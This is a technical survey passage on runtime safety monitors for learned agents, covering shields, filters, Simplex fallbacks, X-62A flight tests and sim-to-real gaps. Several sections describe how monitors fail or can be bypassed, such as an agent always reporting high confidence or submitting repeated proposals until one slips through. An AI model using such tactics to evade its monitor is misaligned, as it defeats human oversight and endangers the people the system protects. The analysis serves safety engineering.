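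Allowing some risk can still be worthwhile. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to fly a simulated delivery drone past buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a shield that allowed no risk, it took the long way round a building. When the shield allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps, the agent flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

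The table shows the acceleration, in m/s², that each method gives a car travelling at 20 m/s when the agent commands it to hold that speed. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap | Switching | Filtering | Blending | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 50 m | 0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −3 |
| 35 m | −6 | −5.5 | −5.1 | −6 |

The shield here replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. A latched switch would behave like the ordinary switch until it first intervened, then brake at 6 m/s² until the car stopped. Only the switching column allows for the brakes' quarter-second delay, so a designer would have to add a margin to the other three columns.

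These methods differ mainly in how early and how abruptly they restrict the agent. A filter or a blend is attractive for a passenger car because it begins to intervene gently. A switch is much simpler, which helps when engineers must check every line of the monitor.

### The layers of protection on the X-62A

The most prominent flight tests of learned agents used the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft, and the school uses it to test experimental controllers. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the aircraft's safeguards, which protect it and its crew from those controllers.

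An experimental controller may fly only within an envelope that is smaller than the aircraft's own. Automatic safety trips monitor quantities such as airspeed, load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). If one of these crosses its limit, the trip turns off the experimental controller, restores the ordinary F-16 controls and hands control to a safety pilot. The gap between the two envelopes gives the pilot room to recover. The pilot can also take over at any time.

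This is latched switching with a human as the fallback controller. A trained pilot can deal with situations that nobody programmed for, but nobody can calculate a recoverable set for a pilot as precisely as for a braking rule. The 2016 incident also showed that a pilot can be unconscious in an emergency.

### Have Leash, a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight

"Have Leash" was a proposed test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed the hazards before anyone built the system, using a method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. For each signal between components, the analyst considers what would happen if a component sent it wrongly, failed to send it, sent it at the wrong time, or sent it for too long or too short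 a time.

In the design, the network's command passes through the filter to a control selector, which determines what reaches the aircraft. The safety pilot's commands reach the selector by a separate route. The safety-trip system switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft crosses a limit or the pilot asks for control. If a fault stops the filter from protecting the aircraft, the filter sends an error signal, and the selector also switches to the pilot.

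These layers can work against each other. If the filter avoided the lead aircraft with a turn that exceeded the load limit, the safety trip would cancel the turn halfway through and leave the pilot to prevent the collision. The analysis therefore requires the filter to work within the limits of the trips, the aircraft's structure and the pilot's body. It does not specify how large a buffer the designers would need to keep the trips from constantly ending the test.

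The filter handles separation and the geofence, and the trips handle the condition of the aircraft, but several other rules depend on the network's training and the pilot's judgement. For example, when the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The wingman should also stay no higher than the lead, so that its pilot can see the other aircraft, and keep out of the lead's jet wash. The filter enforces none of these rules, and the analysis requires the designers to make sure the safety pilot knows this.

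Bad data could defeat both the network and the filter, because both use the lead aircraft's reports of its own position. If a report is wrong, the network may steer towards the lead while the filter calculates that the gap is safe. One safeguard recommended in the analysis is for both aircraft to check that the reported values are plausible. The safety pilot provides a more independent check by keeping the lead in sight.

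The crew may need to change the geofence during the flight, and a new boundary too close to the aircraft could leave it no room to turn. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues concluded that the system should check a new boundary before sending it to the filter. They also assumed that the safety pilot would be flying during any change.

The proposed flights would take place in daylight and good visibility, with planned manoeuvres and no other traffic nearby except perhaps a camera aircraft. Early tests could use a simulated lead aircraft, which the wingman cannot hit. The plan relies on the pilots or ground crew to notice if the flight leaves these conditions, and on the pilots to then end the test. The crew would thus serve as the out-of-distribution detector. This is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves open how an aircraft without a crew would detect unfamiliar conditions.

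Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) address the further step of certification in *Bridging the Gap*. They apply structured safety arguments to a neural network behind such a filter, using US military airworthiness criteria that the network might be unable to meet on its own.

### Learned agents in real dogfights

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports 12 flight tests for two programmes between the 1st and the 16th of that month. The laboratory's own agents practised long-range combat against a simulated opponent. Agents from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, practised close-range dogfighting, also against simulated opponents. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), these agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI,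 Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A safety pilot was on board.

The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA gives no details of these differences, though they would have been more informative than the success. A small error in the simulated engine would affect an envelope calculated in that simulator very differently from a large error in the simulated turning performance.

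The laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official quoted by AFRL credits the safety trips with much of this speed.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes dogfights in 2023 between the X-62A and a crewed F-16. They were part of a campaign of 21 test flights that involved more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision on a straight path. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the agent.

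That result is impressive, but it does not show that the agents were safe, because it concerns only the pilots' switch. Kohler's account does not cover how often the automatic trips intervened, if they did at all. The number of flights is also small. Even if all 21 had been dogfights, each with a 13 per cent chance that the pilot would need the switch, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that no pilot used it.

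The flights also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Good performance in these flights does not show how the agents would cope with a faulty radar or an opponent who ignored a test's safety rules.

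### The Guardrails flights

In September 2024, the X-62A flew with Guardrails, the blending system developed by Singletary and colleagues, monitoring a human pilot instead of a learning agent. The pilot tried to break the system's limits, and the five flights completed all 14 planned trials. The developers published the results in 2026 and believe these flights were the first use of a controller based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

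The simplest trial limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails clamped the command, so when a pilot pulled hard enough on the stick to request more than 4 g, the aircraft received a command for 4 g. In the model, the aircraft approaches the commanded load smoothly without exceeding it. The real aircraft overshot the limit by fractions of a g because its control machinery is more complicated than the model. The overshoot hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but it would matter if something broke at 4 g. Singletary and colleagues still count these trials as successes, and they suggest clamping the command at a slightly lower value or using a better model.

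For the altitude trial, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to push through both, and the aircraft stayed between them. The fallback's share of control, λ, remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. Blending avoided abrupt switches, but control still shifted between the pilot and the fallback as λ rose and fell, so the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit. A steeper increase in λ near the limit would have reduced the bobbing, but the team prioritized leaving the pilot some authority there. Guardrails also began to intervene well above the floor, earlier than its developers wanted.

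The pilot flew straight at the geofence, an invisible boundary, and Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft barely responded.

In the hardest trials, the geofence, altitude limits and load limit applied together, and these limits can conflict. A level turn at a bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. In one trial, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the fence, which brought it close to the 4 g limit. At 76 degrees, a level turn would have needed 4.1 g, so the aircraft would have had to exceed the load limit or start to descend. In a ten-minute trial, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor,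 but again slightly exceeded the load limit at times.

The model behind these results treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees takes about 18.5 seconds to turn 90 degrees, which brings it parallel to a fence straight ahead. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it an extra 370 metres in that time. Guardrails repeats its calculation from the measured position, so it corrects for past drift but not future drift. A designer could add a buffer for the strongest expected wind. The real flights stayed inside the fence, but without such a buffer the mathematical guarantee applies only in still air.

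The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some trials. Guardrails did not control speed, and its model left out the equation for how speed changes. An aircraft can stay within every limit a monitor enforces and still approach a danger those limits don't cover. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

How far these results apply to learning agents depends on how similar the agents' commands are to a pilot's. The proof makes few assumptions about where the commands come from, and a test pilot trying to break the limits tests the monitor hard. But a neural network can reverse its command many times a second, faster than a hand can move a stick, and the flights did not test that. The learned agents of 2022 and 2023 flew under safety trips and a safety pilot, whereas in the Guardrails flights the monitor supervised a human pilot. Neither campaign put a learned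 agent under a monitor of this kind, as Have Leash proposed to do.

### A neural network with a backup planner

A project by Boeing and Collins Aerospace came closer to that combination. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a Boeing neural network planned how a test aircraft should avoid an intruder, and a conventional planner produced a second plan. The Collins monitor predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, checked whether each plan would keep the two aircraft far enough apart, and selected one. Because the monitor switches between whole plans instead of individual control commands, it has longer to choose but depends more on predicting the intruder's path correctly.

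The demonstration included encounters from different directions, a moving patch of bad weather and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. Cofer's slides give no success rates or separation distances, so they show how the team tested the monitor but not how well it worked. Using a defective network was still a good idea, because a flight test barely exercises the monitor if the agent never misbehaves, and natural faults are rare. Cofer had earlier used the same approach with a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the monitoring system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in that network.

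The Boeing network also had a fault that nobody had planted. Engineers analysed the network with Marabou, a program that checks mathematically whether a neural network has a given property. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away. But Cofer reports that it did not turn away when an oncoming intruder was already at the minimum distance. A backup planner can help only if the monitor selects it before the aircraft get that close.

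## Whether the guarantee survives when the agent changes

Engineers who find a fault like the one in Boeing's network will usually retrain the network. They then need to know whether the monitor's safety case still holds or whether they have to assess the whole aircraft again. The argument that it still holds has three premises:

- The monitor permits only recoverable actions, meaning actions after which the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe.
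- The fallback controller works from every state in which it may have to take over.
- No command reaches the machine without passing through the monitor.

If all three are true, the machine stays safe whatever the agent proposes, so engineers can replace the agent without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "separation", because the safety case depends on the monitor and not on the agent.

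### Testing the premises

Claims that a guarantee does not depend on the agent usually rest on a model of the machine. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a certificate that covers any action an agent might request, but it assumes that the machine follows a linear model. The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also accepts any agent. Its proof covers one fixed fallback controller acting on a neural network that approximates the machine's behaviour.

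If the machine changes, the permitted set can become wrong even if the agent stays the same. Suppose wear reduces the car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², but the monitor still intervenes 38.3 metres from the obstacle. The car, travelling at 20 m/s, would then hit it at 11.5 m/s. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports the same effect in simulation, where a shield with outdated parameters allowed collisions, mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Updating the parameters removed the collisions across the range tested, but made the shield intervene more often when the brakes were weak.

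An agent can bypass the monitor physically or logically. Nesti and colleagues prevented a physical bypass on their pendulum by giving only the trusted side of the computer access to the motor. Wan and colleagues describe a logical bypass: the monitor skips its check whenever the agent reports high confidence, so an agent that always did so would control the machine directly. The monitor can safely use the agent's suggestions to remove actions from a certified set, because this never adds an unsafe action.

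### Why repeated proposals defeat a check on each one

Many agents can propose another action when the monitor rejects one. A planner, for example, may generate 50 candidate paths and submit them in turn until one is accepted. Suppose all the candidates are unrecoverable, and the monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly admits 5 per cent of unrecoverable actions. If the test's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of the first ten candidates is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. Over all 50 candidates, the probability rises to 0.92. This can happen even if the agent is not trying to deceive the monitor.

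These figures depend on the errors being independent. In Wan and colleagues' example, the test for each candidate uses a different noisy measurement. If one faulty distance reading affected every test in the same way, ten attempts would be no riskier than one. If the errors never coincided, the probability would be 0.50 after ten attempts and 1 after 20. A designer who does not know how the errors are related can't treat 5 per cent as the risk of the whole process.

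The problem is worst when every available action is bad, which is also when the machine most needs its fallback. If a good action were available, the monitor would normally admit it once the agent proposed it, and the search would end.

### Certifying the whole permitted set

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor calculate the complete set of actions it will permit before it checks any proposal. The designer instead limits the probability that this set contains even one unrecoverable action. If that probability is 5 per cent, an agent can make a thousand proposals without raising the risk above 5 per cent, because the monitor compares them all with the same set.

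The monitor estimates a range of states that very probably includes the true one, and permits only actions that are recoverable from every state in the range. In the shielding example, the car could hold its speed for another half-second if it were known to be travelling at exactly 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres. If the sensors can only place the speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s and the gap between 42 and 48 metres, the monitor has to allow for the worst case, 20.5 m/s and 42 metres. Holding speed would then leave 31.8 metres when the car needs 35.0 to stop, so the monitor removes that action. Braking at 3 m/s² would leave 32.1 metres when the car needs 30.1, so the monitor permits it.

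The range has to cover all the state variables together. A drone with 13 state variables might have a separate 95 per cent interval for each. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

The probability of a safety violation during a run is then at most

Γ + Σε_t + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, and η is the probability that the fallback's certificate fails. At each step t, ε_t is the probability that the monitor permits an action that is unrecoverable from at least one state in the range. These probabilities add up over time, so an ε_t of one in a million, with ten checks a second, adds 0.036 to the bound every hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the permitted set by a fixed procedure without random sampling, which can make every ε_t zero.

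The theorem covers even an agent that knows the true state and every measurement error. At worst, such an agent proposes an unrecoverable action whenever the permitted set contains one. Limiting the chance that the set contains one is therefore both necessary and sufficient to limit executed unrecoverable proposals for every agent.

The result about actual harm is weaker. A sound permitted set, a certified fallback and the absence of a bypass are together sufficient for safety, but Wan and colleagues do not claim that a sound set is necessary, since a machine may survive an action that nobody could certify. The theorem also takes the fallback's certificate as given, gives no method for calculating which actions are recoverable, and covers only one monitor on one route to the controls. When its conditions hold, a poor agent leaves the fallback in control more of the time, which makes the machine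 less useful but no less safe.

### States the monitor cannot tell apart

No method of calculating the permitted set can make up for missing information. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from an obstacle, and the monitor must either allow or block the agent's choice to hold its speed for another quarter of a second, which would leave 40 metres. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop on tarmac but 50 metres on gravel, where it brakes at 4 m/s², so the action is recoverable only on tarmac. If the car has not braked recently, its sensors may give almost the same readings on both surfaces.

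Wan and colleagues prove that in such a case

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the upper limit on the probability that the permitted set contains an unrecoverable action when the car is on gravel. β is the probability that the monitor wrongly forbids the car to hold its speed when the car is on tarmac. δ measures how well the available information distinguishes the two surfaces. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event the monitor could observe differs between the surfaces, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

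If δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the monitor permits the action on tarmac at least 95 per cent of the time. What it observes on gravel can change that probability by at most 10 percentage points, so it permits the action there at least 85 per cent of the time, and ᾱ cannot be below 0.85. Reducing ᾱ to 0.01 would require a β of at least 0.89, so the monitor would stop the agent from holding its speed on good tarmac at least 89 per cent of the time.

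The 0.85 applies only when the car is on gravel. If one in 1,000 such decisions took place on gravel, the monitor would permit the unrecoverable action there in about 0.085 per cent of all such decisions, which may still be too often for a car.

The designer has several options. The operator could keep the car off gravel roads, or the monitor could permit only actions that are recoverable on both surfaces. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over. A short brake test could also provide more information. If it raised δ to 0.9, the inequality would allow ᾱ and β to be 0.05 each.

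### Safety margins measured with one policy

The estimated range must remain valid for every agent, but a range or margin measured with one policy may not hold for another. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies a filter that learns a model of the machine from data and adds a margin to its safety constraint to allow for the model's prediction errors. Kushwaha and Biron set this margin to cover 95 per cent of the errors made while one policy was collecting data. On simulated quadrotors, it covered as little as 3 per cent of the errors for the policies that reinforcement learning later produced.

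The collecting policy nearly always responded to the same state with the same action. Only about 3 per cent of the variation in its commands was independent of the state, so the model could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state. Its estimates of how the four motors affected vertical speed were wrong by between 37 and 352 per cent, and one had the wrong sign. The model still predicted well for the collecting policy because the errors cancelled out while the commands followed their usual pattern.

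Adding much larger random variations to the commands during data collection raised typical coverage on quadrotors to 88–96 per cent. Increasing the margin without improving the model was less successful, because the margins had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13, which left the motors too little reserve power to satisfy the altitude constraints reliably.

Kushwaha and Biron also tested each frozen policy together with its filter. The combination received a certificate if at most 8 of 300 new runs were unsafe, which limits the risk per run to 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Of 80 trained policies, 68 received a certificate, and none of these exceeded the limit in 200 further runs. This method needs no assumptions about the accuracy of the model, but it gives up separation because any update to the policy invalidates the certificate.

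A learned safety certificate can have the same dependence. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) depends on the policy and the certificate together, and the developers retrained both for one test system.

### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Many monitors detect only some dangers. The share of crashes that such a monitor prevents is called its coverage. Reusing a measured coverage figure for a new agent assumes that coverage stays the same when the agent changes. Under that assumption, if the new agent alone would crash 10 times in a million kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes, the estimate is one crash over the same distance.

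Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the assumption in the CARLA driving simulator. They saved a learning agent at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The monitor was a conventional program that detected obstacles from laser measurements and applied the brakes.

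The team first ran each scenario without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then repeated the run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the danger. The table shows the results in the lightest traffic.

| Version of the agent | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
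|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Version 5 crashed least often on its own, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often than version 2. The difference was larger when the team doubled the number of vehicles. In that traffic, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. An engineer who had applied version 2's coverage to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

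Suppose a monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes into stationary cars but only 20 per cent of crashes with cars that cut in. Without the monitor, an agent would cause 80 crashes of the first kind and 20 of the second. The monitor prevents 76 of these 100 crashes, a coverage of 76 per cent, and 24 remain. After more training, the agent would cause 20 crashes into stationary cars and 30 with cars that cut in. The total without the monitor has halved, but the monitor now prevents only 24 of the 50, so the number of crashes with the monitor rises from 24 to 26.

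This does not contradict Wan and colleagues' theorem. A monitor that misses some dangers fails their first condition, and an average over one agent's mistakes does not limit what another agent might do.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that their agent was immature and that their numbers do not apply to real cars. Even at its best, the agent crashed at least once every four kilometres or so. Their method also prevented the monitor from causing crashes through unnecessary braking. The study shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. They conclude that engineers need to assess the agent and monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than assessing them separately.

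Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. A recent vision-language model judged from an image whether a simulated robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. In some of the remaining failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray's floor. The model accepted 50.0 per cent of these as successes, compared with 31.1 per cent before training.

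The camera was low and in front of the tray, so the rim could hide the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. Training had removed most of the obvious failures, so a larger proportion of the remaining ones were hidden. The simulator, not the judge, had selected the successful attempts used for training, so the arm had not learned to fool the judge.

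Here the better policy still made the system more reliable. Undetected failures of this type fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, because the drop in failures outweighed the rise in the share that the monitor missed. Engineers therefore need to know both that share and how often missed failures occur.

### Returning control to an agent that is still learning

An agent that learns in operation may change many times a minute, so separation would be especially useful for it. The original Simplex system disabled a rejected controller until someone turned it on again, but a learning agent needs a way to regain control automatically.

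*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, proposes two rules for returning control to the agent. The monitor can simulate the agent for a set number of steps and return control if it would not have to intervene in any of them, or it can wait until the machine is well inside the boundary at which the fallback takes over. When the paper's simulated rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over about 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The agent regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. A badly chosen return rule could cause frequent switching but would not make the rover unsafe, provided the monitor still checks every action.

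*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time. It calculates this time from how quickly the fallback reduces a measure of the machine's distance from its target. If the measure falls by at least 20 per cent per step, it reaches a tenth of its starting value within 11 steps.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a smaller copy of the safe set. For a robot simulated on rough ground, this smaller set extended to 60 per cent of each safety limit. The fallback takes over when the robot reaches the edge of the smaller set and returns control to the agent when the robot is back inside. Because both switches happen at the same edge, an agent that kept pushing the robot outwards could cause repeated switching.

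### How the agent learns from interventions

While the fallback drives the rover, the agent in Neural Simplex continues to propose actions, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulator calculates where each one would have led after one step, so the agent can learn from dangerous actions without endangering the rover. The agent receives a reward of −20,000 for an unrecoverable action and 10,000 for one that reaches the target.

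Phan and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one on a simulated pendulum. The simpler method replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the agent on the replacement. After a million training steps, agents trained this way produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties did so in none. The replacements probably kept the agent from learning that its own proposals were bad.

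Cao and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with replacement. When the fallback intervenes, their system records the fallback's action in the agent's training memory in place of the agent's own. Mao and colleagues keep the fallback's experience in a separate memory and can draw on it more heavily as the machine approaches a safety limit. Both use a reward that indicates at each step whether the machine is moving towards the centre of its safe region, which may explain why the fallback's examples were more useful to their agents. Cao's agent also had a fixed component based on a physical model, so it did not have to learn everything from the examples.

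Filtering can also stop an agent from learning at all. In 4 of Kushwaha and Biron's 10 training runs with a cart and pole, the agent never learned the task. In a stalled run, the filter converted 55 per cent of the possible commands into the same action, so the agent could not learn that some were better than others. Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the filter corrected a command fixed all four runs. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also trains agents with the filter they will have in operation, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

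### What the experiments showed

Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the retrained agent without a monitor from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. But after the first 20,000 updates, the average reward was lower than before retraining, and more runs ended without reaching the target in time.

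Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can only turn the insulin pump off, because nothing in the system can reverse an excessive dose. The team deliberately gave the agent too little initial training, and the fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Both tests assumed that the monitor knew the machine's full state, so they did not address the problem of states that look alike.

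Cao and colleagues tested their system on a real four-legged robot. They trained the agent in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, then set the real robot's target speed to 0.35 m/s. The robot broke its safety limits when the agent controlled it alone, but stayed within them when the fallback was available, even in the first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the team turned the fallback off for a demonstration, and the robot walked safely with only the agent in control.

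Mao and colleagues added harder disturbances: they kicked and pushed a real robot, dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back, and interrupted its computing platform. The robot stayed safe in the combinations they demonstrated. They also compared several designs on a route with four waypoints, in a simulation with uneven ground and patches of ice. After two waypoints, a robot using Neural Simplex collided with an obstacle and one using another form of run-time assurance fell. Real-DRL completed the route in 45.3 seconds, and its fallback alone took 55.5. The paper gives only one outcome for each design, so the comparison does not establish failure rates.

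Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the fallback. The two designs that failed used a fixed model of the robot, while Real-DRL updates its model from the current state whenever the fallback takes over. In a separate test on stony ground, Real-DRL's fallback also failed to keep the robot safe when its model was fixed. Separation still depends on a fallback that suits the conditions, even when the agent can change freely.

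Calculating a new fallback took about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 36 on a smaller computer of the kind used in robots. The robot's control cycle lasted 33 milliseconds, so the smaller computer could deliver the new fallback a cycle late. The safety proof assumes a limit on the model's error. If the error exceeds it, the system adds a correction based on the difference between the predicted and actual states. This correction is approximate and comes only after the error has appeared, so it may be too late when a robot first steps onto ice.

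An agent that learns to avoid interventions learns to be safe only in the respects the monitor checks. In Kushwaha and Biron's three-dimensional quadrotor tests, their main filtered agent never broke a protected limit under normal conditions. But it broke other limits on speed, angle or rotation in 6.3 per cent of time steps in one task and 12.6 per cent in the other, about as often as an agent trained without a filter.

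Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training an agent on the monitor's alarms would further reduce the monitor's coverage. In a related case, Guan and colleagues trained robot arms on attempts that a judge had accepted, and the effects varied across eight combinations of judge, task and camera position.

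## How far safety in simulation predicts safety in the world

Cao and colleagues trained a walking agent in a simulator, and it broke the safety limits when it controlled the real robot alone. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and in the world under the same policy. For safety, the relevant difference is in harm. If a car controlled by a policy and its monitor crashes on 1 of 10,000 simulated drives and on 10 of 10,000 real ones, the gap is 9 crashes per 10,000 drives.

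*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of this gap and distinguishes two ways it misleads engineers. A simulator that is more benign than the world creates "false confidence" because failures that occur on the road never appear in it, so an envelope drawn in it is too large. A harsher simulator creates "false alarms", simulated failures that do not recur in reality, and these make the envelope needlessly small.

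A gap in task performance between simulation and the world is different from a gap in safety. A car with a weaker engine than its simulated twin arrives late but may crash no more often. A car with weaker brakes may match its simulated average speed and lane position for months, because the difference becomes dangerous only in an emergency. Visual realism can't replace a safety comparison either, since a photorealistic simulator can still model the brakes incorrectly. Of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 107 compared sensor data or perception, while only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

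### Where the gap comes from

The most obvious source of the gap between simulation and the world is dynamics, meaning how the machine responds to commands. Real tyres, slopes, loads and brakes all differ from their models. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared a real car with its simulated copy and found that the copy turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

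Sensing is often harder to reproduce. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, practitioners named lighting, shadows, reflections and materials among the effects that are costly or difficult to simulate.

Delay depends on the computer in the vehicle, which may be slower than the one that ran the simulation. If the delay in the braking example were 0.4 seconds instead of 0.25, the car would travel 8 metres instead of 5 before slowing, and would hit the obstacle at 6 m/s even with perfect brakes.

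Simulated people may also behave differently from real ones. A simulated pedestrian may walk in a straight line at a fixed speed, whereas a real one may stop, turn back or respond to the car. If every simulated driver gives way, an agent can learn to merge aggressively without causing a crash in simulation.

A simulator can reproduce every situation perfectly and still give the wrong crash rate if those situations are more or less common in simulation than in the world. Suppose an agent crashes on one in 100,000 dry drives and one in 1,000 wet drives. If 1 per cent of simulated drives and 10 per cent of real drives are wet, the agent crashes about twice per 100,000 drives in simulation and about 11 times per 100,000 in the world.

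Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, found a large effect of this kind within simulation. Their learned controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. It had succeeded in 90.11 per cent of runs on dry asphalt from a single starting state. They then tested it under 1,152 combinations of settings, including the weather, how settled the car was at the start, and the speed and angle at which the controller switched between phases of the turn. With the same 10-degree tolerance, it completed the turn in only 215 runs (18.7 per cent). In 20 of these, the car was still rotating or sliding when the controller handed back control, leaving 195 acceptable runs (16.9 per cent).

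The low figure shows that a high score under training conditions establishes little about performance under other conditions. It does not predict a success rate on real roads, because the grid weighted extreme settings as heavily as ordinary ones and also changed the controller's own timing.

### The monitor inherits the simulator's error

Suppose the braking figure used to set the car's 38.3-metre trigger boundary came from a simulator, but the real car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop. The car then crashes at about 11.5 m/s, as it did with the worn brakes described earlier.

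The monitor has worked as designed, but the correct boundary, including the delay, is 55 metres. For the last 16.7 metres before it intervenes, the monitor lets the agent continue even though the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. Another million simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because every run would use the same simulated brakes. The agent's own tests would not reveal it either, because an agent trained in that simulator has learned when to brake from the same wrong figure. The same error therefore affects both the recoverable set and the validated region.

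If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones by a fraction s, the car hits the obstacle at 20√s m/s. Even a 1 per cent shortfall gives an impact at 2 m/s, and a 10 per cent shortfall gives one at 6.3 m/s. The boundary has no margin for error in the brakes, so the designer has to add one.

Filters are also subject to the simulator's errors, because the basic barrier functions they use need a model of both the agent and its environment, as Guerrier and colleagues point out.

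### Why worst-case bounds say little over long horizons

Engineers might hope to calculate the largest gap that a given simulator error could cause. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a standard bound. At each step the policy incurs a cost between 0 and c_max, for example 1 if the car is too close to another vehicle and 0 otherwise. A cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later costs count for less. The expected total cost in the world then differs from the expected total in the simulator by at most

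ε = c_max/(1 − γ) × [ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)].

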